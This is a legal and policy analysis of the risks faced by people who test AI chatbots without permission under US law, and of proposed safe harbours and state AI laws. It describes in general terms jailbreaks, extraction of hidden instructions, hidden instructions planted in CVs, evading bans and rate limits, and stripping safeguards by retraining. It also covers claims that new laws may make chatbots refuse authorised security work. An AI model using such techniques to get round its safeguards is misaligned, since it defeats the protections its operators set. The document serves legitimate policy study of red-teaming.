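The policy does not bind state prosecutors, and states have their own hacking laws. Xiao and colleagues recount that in 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against someone who had discovered and disclosed that a state website was leaking private data.

The policy also leaves companies free to sue under the Act, but a company usually has to show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating and repairing damage. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court associated these losses with technological harm, such as corrupted files. A company would therefore struggle to sue over bad publicity alone, but would have a stronger claim if a tester corrupted its training data and it had to rebuild a model.

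### The 2024 decision on digital locks

Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's permission. The measure must normally require people to supply information or apply a process, such as entering a password, to access the work. Longpre and colleagues warned that companies could sue testers under this section, and that wilful circumvention for profit can be a crime. A company might claim that the software behind its chatbot is the copyrighted work and that the chatbot's safeguards are the measure controlling access to it.

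The Librarian of Congress grants the exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. HackerOne, the advocacy group OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns on the law of security research, asked that it also cover other kinds of AI and other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics that included Longpre joined them. In August 2024, according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the supporters told officials that the exemption should cover all good-faith research into AI trustworthiness, not only security or safety.

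The opponents were ACT (a trade association for app developers), the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. They argued that the proposal was so broad that it could apply to "any computer under the sun", including disc players with AI features. They also said that the supporters had not identified any lock that testers needed to break, and that Congress should decide such questions. In their most effective argument, their lawyer told the hearing that if fear of breaking a company's terms was stopping research projects, "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

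The Register, Shira Perlmutter, largely agreed. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she recommended refusing the petition, and the Librarian followed her recommendation. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright's fair use rule. But the petition's supporters also had to show that section 1201 was the obstacle to it. She examined three kinds of barrier on hosted AI systems and found that none was likely to raise a problem under that section.

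The login was the barrier most like a conventional lock. Breaking into a login system could violate section 1201, but the supporters had described people who opened new accounts with valid details or borrowed a colleague's. Most federal trial courts have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention, because the password check works as designed and lets the person in. Perlmutter added that this was "not an approval of this conduct".

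Rate limits, which cap how many messages a user may send in a given period, were even less like a lock, because they make users wait without requiring them to supply anything. One supposed way to evade them was to slow down after each error message, which OpenAI's documentation explains how to do. Another was to change the tester's internet address. Perlmutter thought this was probably not circumvention either, and cited a case in which a website blocked visitors from certain internet providers but anyone could still reach it through a different provider.

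The supporters' main concern was the safeguards themselves, which include filters that screen questions and answers, hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave, and training that makes it less likely to produce harmful text. Perlmutter found that these do not control access in the sense of section 1201, because users do not have to provide a key or anything like one, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through. A jailbreak may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt. The technique in the record closest to conventional lock-breaking adds seemingly random text to a prompt, and Perlmutter doubted that even this bypassed the safeguard in the legal sense.

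Perlmutter also looked for research that section 1201 had prevented and found no examples. The supporters cited a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main tests, partly because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. That was a real obstacle, but it came from Baidu's control over its own service, and an exemption would not have given anyone their account back. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney had banned, opened two more accounts and finished his project, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him under section 1201. The paper by Longpre and colleagues also contained no example of research that the section had stopped. Perlmutter even used the paper against the petition, because it reported that researchers favoured Meta's downloadable models, which they could use without the risk of having an account closed.

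This reasoning helped testers even though they lost. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office saying of the research that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201". If a company accuses a tester of circumvention, the tester can now cite an official analysis concluding that jailbreaks, new accounts and ways around rate limits probably do not count as circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning "good news" for this reason. Perlmutter also feared that an exemption could backfire by implying that anything it left out was illegal.

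The Copyright Office's view is not a court ruling. Perlmutter repeatedly referred to what the record showed, and a company could bring a stronger record to court. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, partly disagreed with the Office and supported an exemption. It agreed that new accounts and rate limits fell outside section 1201, but thought that using a jailbreak to reveal a model's hidden instructions could be circumvention because the developer had trained the model not to disclose them. This argument is stronger for hidden instructions than for most jailbreaks because hidden instructions are an existing text that someone is trying to reach.

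The existing exemption for good-faith security research may not fill the gap. It covers devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or systems whose owner or operator has authorised the work. The same agency asked Perlmutter to read its phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" as including biased or discriminatory outputs. Perlmutter declined, mainly because nobody had requested that change through the proper procedure, and noted that testers would still need authorisation to use the exemption on a hosted system. Perlmutter would also have had "significant reservations" about letting people test other companies' servers without permission, given the risk of abuse and the cost of running AI models.

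Companies still try to use section 1201 against people who use their services in unwelcome ways. Techdirt's *dmca 1201* page reports that in July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by Google against SerpApi, which automatically collects Google's search results and sells access to them. Google may refile. The suit shows that a large AI company is willing to use this law against automated access to its service, though SerpApi is not a safety tester.

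### The 2027 round of exemptions

Supporters of AI research had until 24 August 2026 to petition again in the next round, which will decide the exemptions in force from October 2027 to October 2030. On 28 October, the U.S. Copyright Office issued a notice that grouped the proposals for new, expanded or contested exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due by 22 March.

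Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, names six of the ten classes. They concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and, in two cases, video games. None is about testing AI. The television class involves "jailbreaking", but in the older sense of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device. One of the four classes Gayed does not name could cover AI research. If none does, supporters of such a class will have to wait for the round that takes effect in 2030.

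The Register intends to recommend renewing the exemption for good-faith security research. Gayed also quotes the Office as saying that a separate exemption for academic text and data mining lets researchers break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. The text and data mining exemption helps academics at non-profit institutions who build models or study training data, but it does not permit anyone to test a commercial chatbot.

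### Contracts and secrets

The simplest claim against a jailbreaker is breach of contract, but a company that sues for breach normally has to prove a financial loss. Xiao and colleagues write that the company can usually recover little or nothing unless the researcher has seriously damaged the website. They add that a lawyer may advise a client to break a contract if the benefits outweigh the consequences, but may not advise a client to commit a crime.

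A lawsuit can still be expensive to defend, and a company might try to claim larger damages, as X, formerly Twitter, did against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The non-profit had collected posts from the platform and published reports about hate speech there. X sued, alleging among other things that the group had broken the platform's terms by collecting the posts automatically, and sought compensation for advertising revenue lost after the reports. In March 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the case under the state's law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public matters. Xiao and colleagues explain that the court also refused to let X use claims other than defamation to recover damages for harm to its reputation. X appealed the following month.

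The ruling should help a tester who publishes embarrassing findings about a chatbot, at least in California. The state's law allows early dismissal and makes the losing company pay the defendant's legal fees. Not every state has such a law, and even where one exists, the tester still has to find a lawyer and answer the complaint. The risk is also greater for some testers than others. Xiao and colleagues contrast a tenured professor with a graduate student on a visa, who could lose the right to stay in the country if a fraud case went badly.

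Trade secret law matters mainly when testers extract information from a model. Federal law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It is unlawful to acquire such information by "improper means", which include theft and misrepresentation but not reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it). A tester who reconstructs a chatbot's hidden instructions from its answers could argue that this is reverse engineering. The company could reply that its terms forbid reverse engineering, or that the tester lied to get the account.

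The tester's legal position is weaker if the secret is commercially important, such as the model's internal parameters, and weaker still if they publish it. Testers can often demonstrate the flaw by reporting that the extraction worked, without releasing the extracted material, which gives the company much less to sue over.

### Fraud

Many tests involve lying, such as signing up under an invented name or telling a chatbot that the tester is a nurse who needs to know a lethal dose. Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to fraud law, which could again expose them to prosecution after private lawsuits had become the main risk. They discovered the problem while planning a study of online age checks. They had made sure that they would not access any system without authorisation, but they still needed to give the systems false information.

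The broadest federal offence is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor must prove an important deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications, and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it succeeded. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that wire fraud charges could apply to many attacks on AI that cause financial losses, even if the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not.

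A fraud charge over an ordinary jailbreak should usually fail, because fraud requires a loss of property. The fictional nurse has deceived a machine and received some text, but the company has lost little or nothing. The law is less clear on whether deceiving a machine can be fraud at all. Prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, an activist who downloaded academic articles in bulk from the JSTOR database, with wire fraud partly because he had disguised his computer's identity on the network. The case never reached a verdict.

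A tester who returns under a false name after a ban deceives the company into providing a service it meant to refuse. But if the tester pays the normal price, the company still receives the money it asked for. Xiao and colleagues report that courts disagree about whether this kind of deception is fraud. They advise researchers to pay the usual price and never to use deception to avoid payment. Forged identity documents carry much more legal risk than an invented name, because making or using them is a crime under separate laws.

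Extraction again carries the most risk. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that confidential business information can be property under the fraud laws, so a tester who tricks a system into revealing company secrets may have obtained property even if they make no money. Cases about undercover journalists offer some protection. A federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against the television network ABC over its undercover investigation of an eye clinic, because the only scheme was to expose bad practices. A tester who reveals that a model leaks medical records has a similar argument, but that argument would be weaker for someone who copies the model and tells no one.

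### Models on the tester's own machine

Much of this risk disappears if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its weights (the numerical parameters produced by training) so that anyone can download and run it. A tester who runs the model on their own computer does not need anyone else's authorisation to access it, which removes the basis for an ordinary charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The tester also does not need to open an account under a false name.

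Section 1201 is unlikely to matter for open models either, because anyone can open the published files without bypassing an access control. The U.S. Copyright Office found no evidence that the section had hindered research on these models. Testers sometimes retrain them to see how easily their safeguards can be removed. Perlmutter doubted that this would be circumvention, partly because harmless retraining can weaken the safeguards by accident.

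The answer could be different for a model that a company has encrypted inside an app on the tester's own phone. Decrypting the model would fit the definition of circumvention much better than a jailbreak does. If the work was really about security, the security research exemption might then apply, because the tester lawfully acquired the phone.

An open-weight model still usually comes with a licence, as Meta's Llama does, and a tester who rents a cloud computer to run it must also follow the cloud company's terms. Some outputs, above all child abuse imagery, are illegal to create or keep on any machine.

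Testing an open model also covers less than testing a commercial chatbot, which may have filters and hidden instructions that do not come with the downloaded weights. Companies do not publish the weights of many leading models at all. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot's protections work has to test them on the company's computers.

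## What should a safe harbour for testers contain?

A safe harbour for AI testers has to specify whom it protects, what they may do, and who settles disputes about their conduct. Three American proposals from 2024 differ on these points, partly because one was written for AI companies to adopt, another for the Copyright Office and the third for Congress.

### Three proposals from 2024

Longpre and colleagues drafted two promises for companies to make voluntarily. Under one, the legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue or threaten to sue anyone whose good-faith research follows the company's disclosure policy. It accepts the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up any claim that the tester circumvented a digital lock, and waives terms of service that would forbid the work. HackerOne's standard text for AI research makes similar promises.

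Under the technical safe harbour, the company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith testers. It must not restrict research on the grounds that the results could hurt its interests, and it must restore accounts it wrongly penalised. It must also offer an access programme with independent review and a way to appeal suspensions. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the same researchers listed both rate limits and suspensions as obstacles that a technical safe harbour should address.

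The Hacking Policy Council drafted its proposal as a regulatory exemption from the copyright rule on digital locks. The Copyright Office refused it, but the wording is still a useful attempt to define AI research that is not about security. The exemption would have protected "good-faith AI trustworthiness research", meaning testing an AI system solely to investigate bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. Testers had to work in an environment designed to avoid harm and use what they learned primarily to make the system more trustworthy. The Council took these safeguards from existing exemptions, which also supplied a statement that testers could still be liable under other laws, including hacking law.

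In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) asked Congress to add generative AI to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that included a safe harbour for research on social media. They did not draft the addition, so Congress would have had to settle most of the details. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, published their memo.

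A second draft measure would have expanded a bug bounty that Congress had already told the Department of Defense to create for the AI models it was adopting. That bounty covered only security flaws. The draft gave the department 180 days to include "unsafe model behaviors" and required its contracts to allow for the bounty where appropriate. The government could then have used its position as a customer to get testing that companies don't let the public do. Klyman and colleagues report that several companies said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises alone.

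| Design choice | Longpre and colleagues | Hacking Policy Council | Klyman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Anyone, for protection from lawsuits; mainly people at recognised institutions, for protection of accounts | Anyone who lawfully acquired the device or has the system owner's permission | Left to Congress |
| Which flaws count? | Any flaw, including all output that the usage policy forbids | Bias, discrimination, infringement and harmful outputs | Safety and trustworthiness flaws |
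| What must testers do? | Report promptly, protect data, avoid harm, delay publication | Avoid harm and use the results to improve trustworthiness | Follow "strict rules", not spelled out |
| Which liability goes? | The company's own civil claims | Liability for breaking digital locks | Left to Congress |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone; a court if necessary | A court | Left to Congress |
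| What can a banned tester do? | Appeal, and get the account back if the ban was wrong | Nothing under this rule | Left to Congress |

### Who qualifies

A safe harbour can protect everyone who meets its conditions, or only vetted people. Longpre and colleagues made their legal safe harbour open to anyone, following an earlier proposal that protection for social media research should depend on how people conduct it, not on who they are.

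Account protection is harder to offer to everyone, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone who seems to be misusing its model. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that companies let universities, non-profits or government bodies approve testers. Each organisation would receive API keys, codes that identify who is sending requests to the model. It could give access to researchers it chose but would be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want data from Meta's social media platforms.

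The weakness is that a company could choose only friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues wanted the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and other support, to help choose them.

For companies unwilling to hand over this decision, the paper outlines a system of registration and appeals. Researchers would register their names, API key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. When the company's filters flagged an account, staff would look for it in the register and could suspend it if it wasn't there. If it was, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, that the flagged prompts matched the plan, and that nothing suggested a breach of the disclosure policy. A company that still had concerns could suspend the account, but would have to give its reasons to the institution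 or the researcher's supervisor. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

This gives a company better evidence than a suspicious prompt, but the institutional test would exclude people who need protection. Reid Southen, the co-author whom Midjourney repeatedly banned, is an artist and would have had to find a university or research group to vouch for him. A register could also accept a record of useful flaw reports, so that independent testers could qualify.

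*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends more formal vetting through an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still work on audits in limited roles. Accreditation makes sense for auditors who will see a company's confidential records, but it is a heavy requirement for someone who wants to test a public chatbot's answers about nut allergies.

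### Which flaws and acts count

A safe harbour limited to security would be easiest to define but would leave out much of what AI testers look for. The Justice Department's computer crime section told the Copyright Office that the existing security exemption might not cover research into bias and other harmful outputs, and recommended protecting that research too. The Hacking Policy Council chose the word "trustworthiness" to include such research because US government guidance and international standards already used the term.

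Opponents worried more about the Council's definition of an AI system, which included any software or hardware that operates even partly using AI. At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), a lawyer for the body that licenses Blu-ray copy protection described a disc player with an AI tool that sharpens the picture. If the tool treated people of different races differently, could a tester break the locks on the player, or even on the disc? Harley Geiger, who runs the Council, called this a "terrific example" of research that deserved protection. Such research does deserve protection, but that does not mean the tester should be free to decrypt films. A safe harbour could meet much of the objection by allowing testers to bypass only the locks they need to bypass for the test.

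Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour that covers investigation of the system's behaviour, including anything the company's usage policy forbids, so it needs no list of harms. It would clearly cover investigating an AI agent that falsely claims to have finished a task. Under the Council's wording, a tester would have to argue that the false claim was a harmful output.

A safe harbour should cover the methods testers need to find a flaw as well as the flaw itself. Geiger's main example at the hearing was a researcher who loses an account while testing for discrimination and opens another. Yet the Council's text kept the security exemption's condition that testers must have lawfully acquired the device or have the operator's permission. A company that has banned a researcher is unlikely to have given permission, so the text might not have protected the researcher in the Council's own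 example. A safe harbour for hosted models should state whether testers may open several accounts, send automated prompts or try to extract hidden instructions.

The word "solely" can also create doubt about whether paid researchers qualify. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy told the hearing that a researcher who receives a bounty might not be testing solely for good-faith purposes. Geiger was less concerned, recalling that the Copyright Office had already said that publishing a paper or doing the research as part of a job did not disqualify anyone. A drafter could state this in the rule itself.

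### What testers owe in return

Longpre and colleagues would require testers, in exchange for protection, to test only the systems that the policy covers and avoid disrupting them. Testers must report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal. They must not deliberately seek other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

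These duties come from software security, and some of them transfer well to AI. An AI company, like a software company, needs a way to receive reports and time to act on them. The deletion rule transfers less well, because a tester who deletes everything may be unable to prove that a model revealed someone's medical history. It would be better to let testers keep redacted evidence until the company has confirmed the flaw.

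The Council's wording did not require testers to report anything. This would suit someone who finds that a model discriminates, since the public may have more use for that information than the developer does, but not someone who finds a reliable way to get instructions for a weapon. Reporting duties should therefore depend on what the tester finds. HackerOne warns against making protection depend on terms that testers accept when they submit a report, because this leaves the legal status of their earlier work unclear.

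The 90-day period is based on the assumption that a company can repair the flaw and that users will be safer afterwards. A programmer can often fix a conventional bug by correcting the faulty line of code, but retraining a model or adding a filter may only make a jailbreak work less often. If testers had to stay silent until the flaw was gone, some could never publish. A fixed date avoids this if testers may then describe the weakness in general terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for invited testers.

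A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on several developers' models may have to follow several disclosure timetables. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne described a related problem at the U.S. Copyright Office hearing, in which testers hired to examine a customer's product discover a flaw in another company's model that the product runs on. Cohen said there had been concern about whether to report such flaws without protection from that company. A safe harbour could protect anyone who passes a report to other affected developers, and have those developers agree on one publication date.

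Some findings would be dangerous to publish even after a reasonable delay. Longpre and colleagues leave these to each company's disclosure policy, and note that researchers disagree about whether to release methods or prompts at all. Stanford HAI notes that generative AI has no well-established norms for disclosing flaws. If a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons still works after 90 days, someone other than the company should decide how long the prompts stay secret, because the company would benefit from keeping them secret even if the danger had passed.

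### Which claims go and who decides

Klyman and colleagues supported the copyright exemption but acknowledged that it would not be enough for researchers who still feared liability under anti-hacking law. Company promises also have gaps, so only legislation could deal with all the possible legal claims at once.

Even legislation could leave testers exposed to lawsuits after the test if it protects access to the model but not publication of the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of an auditor who publishes a critical finding in good faith and is then sued because the company's share price fell. Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they examine, so the threat of such lawsuits may lead them to turn down work on the most dangerous systems. Legislators would still need to allow claims against auditors who knowingly publish falsehoods or do careless work on which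 others rely.

Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company should not have sole discretion to judge good faith. They expect testers to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes the same approach and would make testers show that they met the conditions. This lets people start work without asking permission, but it gives little reassurance to a student who cannot afford a lawyer. Specific conditions would reduce the uncertainty, because it is easier to prove that a report arrived within seven days than that a tester behaved "responsibly".

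A court is even less useful to a tester who has lost an account and needs it for next week's experiment. The appeal that Longpre and colleagues propose would be faster, though a 30-day wait could still ruin a short project. The promise they want companies to make includes reinstatement but not a refund. It would be fair to expect a company to return the fees for any period in which it wrongly locked out a paying tester.

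### Objections

Companies object that attackers will claim to be researchers. Morgan Reed, president of the app developers' association ACT, told the U.S. Copyright Office hearing that a tester who gives no notice is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker", and that a company would be negligent not to block them. Reed asked whether good-faith researchers would carry some kind of token that let them through. Geiger replied that companies could keep blocking anyone they liked. The exemption would only protect researchers from liability afterwards.

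That answer is convincing if the safe harbour covers only lawsuits. An attacker who claimed its protection would still have to prove good faith, and terms of service are unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime anyway. The answer does not work for a technical safe harbour, which restricts a company's ability to block users.

A company cannot tell from its logs alone whether a request for malware came from a researcher or a criminal, because both could type the same words. Registering before any dispute and reporting flaws promptly after the test provide further evidence of good faith, but not proof. A patient attacker could register a plausible project, report a few minor flaws and keep the most effective jailbreak secret. Companies would therefore still need to limit what registered testers can do with the most dangerous capabilities. Longpre and colleagues believe that the benefits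 of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but they acknowledge that others may disagree and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

Vetting also risks bringing back the favouritism that a safe harbour should reduce. Longpre told the hearing that his laboratory at MIT had emailed OpenAI before a planned project and never received a reply. Reed answered that Longpre could have emailed him, or asked Geiger, whose advisory committee included people from Microsoft and Google. That doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know Reed or Geiger. Longpre pointed out that companies may have only one or two people answering such emails, while thousands of researchers might want to test. Having universities approve researchers would make it harder for companies to exclude their critics, but universities could then exclude people themselves.

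Published flaws may also help attackers, since a published jailbreak saves them the work of finding one. Klyman and colleagues argue that testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because not every attacker has the resources of a foreign government. It is more plausible for simple jailbreaks that many people could discover than for rare ones that took an expert months. Klyman and colleagues argue more convincingly that a safe harbour protects only people who follow its rules. Those rules can require testers to delay publication, whereas someone who publishes anonymously for fear of a lawsuit need not wait.

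AI agents have made a practical objection more serious, because an agent can test a system around the clock and report every suspected flaw, including ones that do not exist, while the company may have only a few people to read the reports. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), published by the makers of an AI testing tool, describes a HackerOne update as the first response by a major platform to automated testers. It argues that such tools now have to follow a written conduct policy and avoid spoiling a programme "for the next researcher". The audit shows that people in the industry take the problem seriously, but it does not measure how many bad reports agents produce.

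A safe harbour could require a person to reproduce each flaw before reporting it, and hold that person responsible for what any AI agent they use does. It could also cap the number of automated requests. Steven Englund, representing film, music, news and video game trade groups, told the hearing that rate limits stop one user from taking scarce capacity from others. Longpre responded that the researchers he knew paid for their accounts and used them normally. That is a fair defence of someone typing prompts by hand, but a much weaker one of someone running a thousand agents.

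### One case under two rules

Suppose a freelance journalist wants to know whether a chatbot ranks job applicants differently depending on the ethnic background their names suggest. They submit hundreds of invented CVs, some with hidden instructions, and the company suspends their account. The terms allow only one account per person, but the journalist opens another with a new email address, credit card and IP address, and pays the normal price. They finish the test, report the bias to the company and publish the results 90 days later.

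The open legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues drafted does not require the journalist to belong to an institution. It covers research on bias, and the company has waived terms that would prevent the research, arguably including the limit of one account. The suspension is harder to resolve, because the company could say that it withdrew its permission, and the Power Ventures ruling shows that this can matter under hacking law. The journalist could reply that the company's public promise still authorised the research. The draft does not settle this, but it could be amended to state that a suspension does not withdraw authorisation unless the company explains in writing which condition the tester broke.

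Under a vetted rule, the company could suspend the unregistered journalist and would have made no promise about the second account. If the journalist had registered the project through a university, staff could have matched the flagged prompts to the plan and left the account open. The journalist would then not have needed a second account, and opening one would have been unwise because its key would not have been in the register.

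The company would also have learned from the registration what the journalist was testing and which requests to watch. If it wanted a flattering result, it could have adjusted the chatbot's answers about job applicants before the test ended. If the journalist had noticed the chatbot inventing criminal records for some applicants, investigating this would have taken them outside the registered plan. A company could avoid most of these problems by extending protection from lawsuits to anyone who meets the conditions, exempting only registered testers from automatic suspension, and letting those testers amend their plans as they work.

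## Do US AI laws and bills protect testers?

Four American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, but none of these laws protects outsiders who test a model without the developer's invitation. The widest survey is *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) by Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers. In August 2026, the group reviewed ten bills in seven states, of which California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut had each enacted one.

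Most of the bills require large developers to take steps such as publishing a safety framework (a written plan for managing catastrophic risks) and reporting serious incidents. Disclose.io found that none of the bills creates a new offence or liability for researchers. It also found no safe harbour in them for good-faith security research.

Disclose.io was mainly asking about people who use an AI model as a tool to test other systems, such as a researcher who has a hospital's permission to attack its network and asks a chatbot to sort the scan results. Someone who jailbreaks the chatbot itself is instead testing the AI company's system, and the state laws do not protect that person either.

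### Could the laws make chatbots refuse security work?

Disclose.io argues that the laws could harm research indirectly. Suppose a state requires a developer to reduce the risk that its model will contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack. To comply, the developer restricts abilities that could lead to one, such as finding weak points in a network. Its filters then detect a request for help with a scan, which could come from the hospital's researcher or from a criminal. Most of the bills give the developer no reason to check whether the user has permission, so refusing is safer.

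Disclose.io labels this an inference, since no bill orders developers to refuse such requests. It also acknowledges that AI companies were already refusing to help with hacking before legislators drafted the bills, and that the laws concern disasters far larger than anything an authorised test would cause. The argument is plausible, but supporting it would require comparing refusals before and after the laws took effect. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies change their filters for many reasons.

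Developers' incentive to refuse requests depends on each bill's wording. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", so even minor help from a chatbot could count. California, New York and Illinois cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes a researcher who directs each step, but perhaps not one who leaves an AI agent to probe a hospital's network overnight. California also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, which gives developers less reason to refuse a textbook explanation of an attack.

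### Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) deals with authorised testing better than the other laws. It defines a cyberattack as accessing a computer, network or information without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, and also impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. The overnight test of the hospital's network is not a cyberattack under this definition because the hospital agreed to it. California and Illinois use the word "cyberattack" without defining it.

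Disclose.io recommends the definition to other states but explains that it is not a safe harbour. Such a definition can keep an authorised test from being classed as a catastrophic risk, but it does not forbid the developer to treat the test as misuse, as a safe harbour would. A company's chatbot could still refuse to help the hospital's researcher, and the company could still close the researcher's account.

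In Connecticut, the definition mainly affects which reports qualify for protection, because it belongs to a section that protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Disclose.io describes it as limiting the risks that a developer must plan for, but Kilpatrick Townsend's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* points out that the state, unlike California, does not require safety plans. The definition would help researchers more in a state that requires developers to reduce catastrophic risks.

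The definition does not protect someone who jailbreaks a chatbot without permission. It covers attacks that a model might carry out, and does not change the hacking or contract law that applies to people who attack the model.

Another part of the Connecticut law may help testers more in practice. Since October 2026, companies have had to disclose the key terms in writing before selling an AI subscription to a Connecticut resident. These include any limits the company may impose in response to the customer's conduct, and whether it has discretion to cut off access. A tester can therefore learn about the risk of suspension before paying. The company can still suspend the account, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule.

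### What the other state laws require

California's law, SB 53, was the first of the four. Its text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each time they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had involved very few.

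SB 53 does help invited testers in one respect. Giving someone access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give evaluators access before it publishes the report that must accompany a release. Illinois has the same exception and extends it to research.

SB 53 gives uninvited testers little more than a way to contact developers. Developers must publish contact details and any general restrictions on using the model, but they don't have to reply or relax a ban on jailbreaking. Members of the public can also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, which must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Most incidents in this category involve actual death or injury, so a working jailbreak would usually not qualify. A model deceiving its developer during a test designed to provoke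 deception would not qualify either.

The California and Illinois laws both leave existing rights and remedies in place, so a company that could sue a tester for breach of contract before they took effect still can.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its ten sections cover subjects such as transparency, reporting and violations, and none is devoted to testers. Disclose.io found no safe harbour in the act either.

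The lack of protection matters partly because California depends on outsiders to notice when a company breaks its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An independent tester could help the state by showing that a safeguard in a company's published framework does not work, but under present law might have to break the company's terms to do so.

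### What happened to California's expert advice

California's legislators could draw on a June 2025 report, requested by the governor, in which Bommasani and colleagues recommended a safe harbour like those that protect cybersecurity testers. They argued that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs, and that these people have more varied backgrounds and lack the commercial ties that contractors have to developers.

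The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in September that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Many became law, including public safety frameworks and incident reporting, but the safe harbour did not. One of the report's principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency. SB 53's opening findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations.

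This does not prove that legislators considered a safe harbour and rejected it. The report endorsed no particular bill, and a legislator could have thought the subject belonged in separate legislation. But legislators did remove other provisions on outside scrutiny. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes a draft that would have required developers to disclose how long outside evaluators had access to a model before its release, whether those evaluators were independent, and what the developer had stopped them from revealing. The draft would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop firms assessing catastrophic risks for them from reporting certain concerns to the authorities. Amendments at that stage added annual audits from 2030.

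By September, the bill no longer included the audits or the whistleblower protections for contractors. According to the committee's later analysis, they were cut to address opponents' concerns. Even the stronger draft would have helped only evaluators who worked with the developer, by letting more of them speak about what they found. It would not have protected an artist or student who tests a chatbot from an ordinary account.

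A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, concluded that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models. Singer had been one of the two lead writers of the 2025 report.

### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois restored the idea of an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls mandatory independent audits the most notable addition to the model set by California and New York. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it follows the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency.

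The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can require confidentiality, restrict note-taking and copying, and make the auditor work on the developer's premises. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

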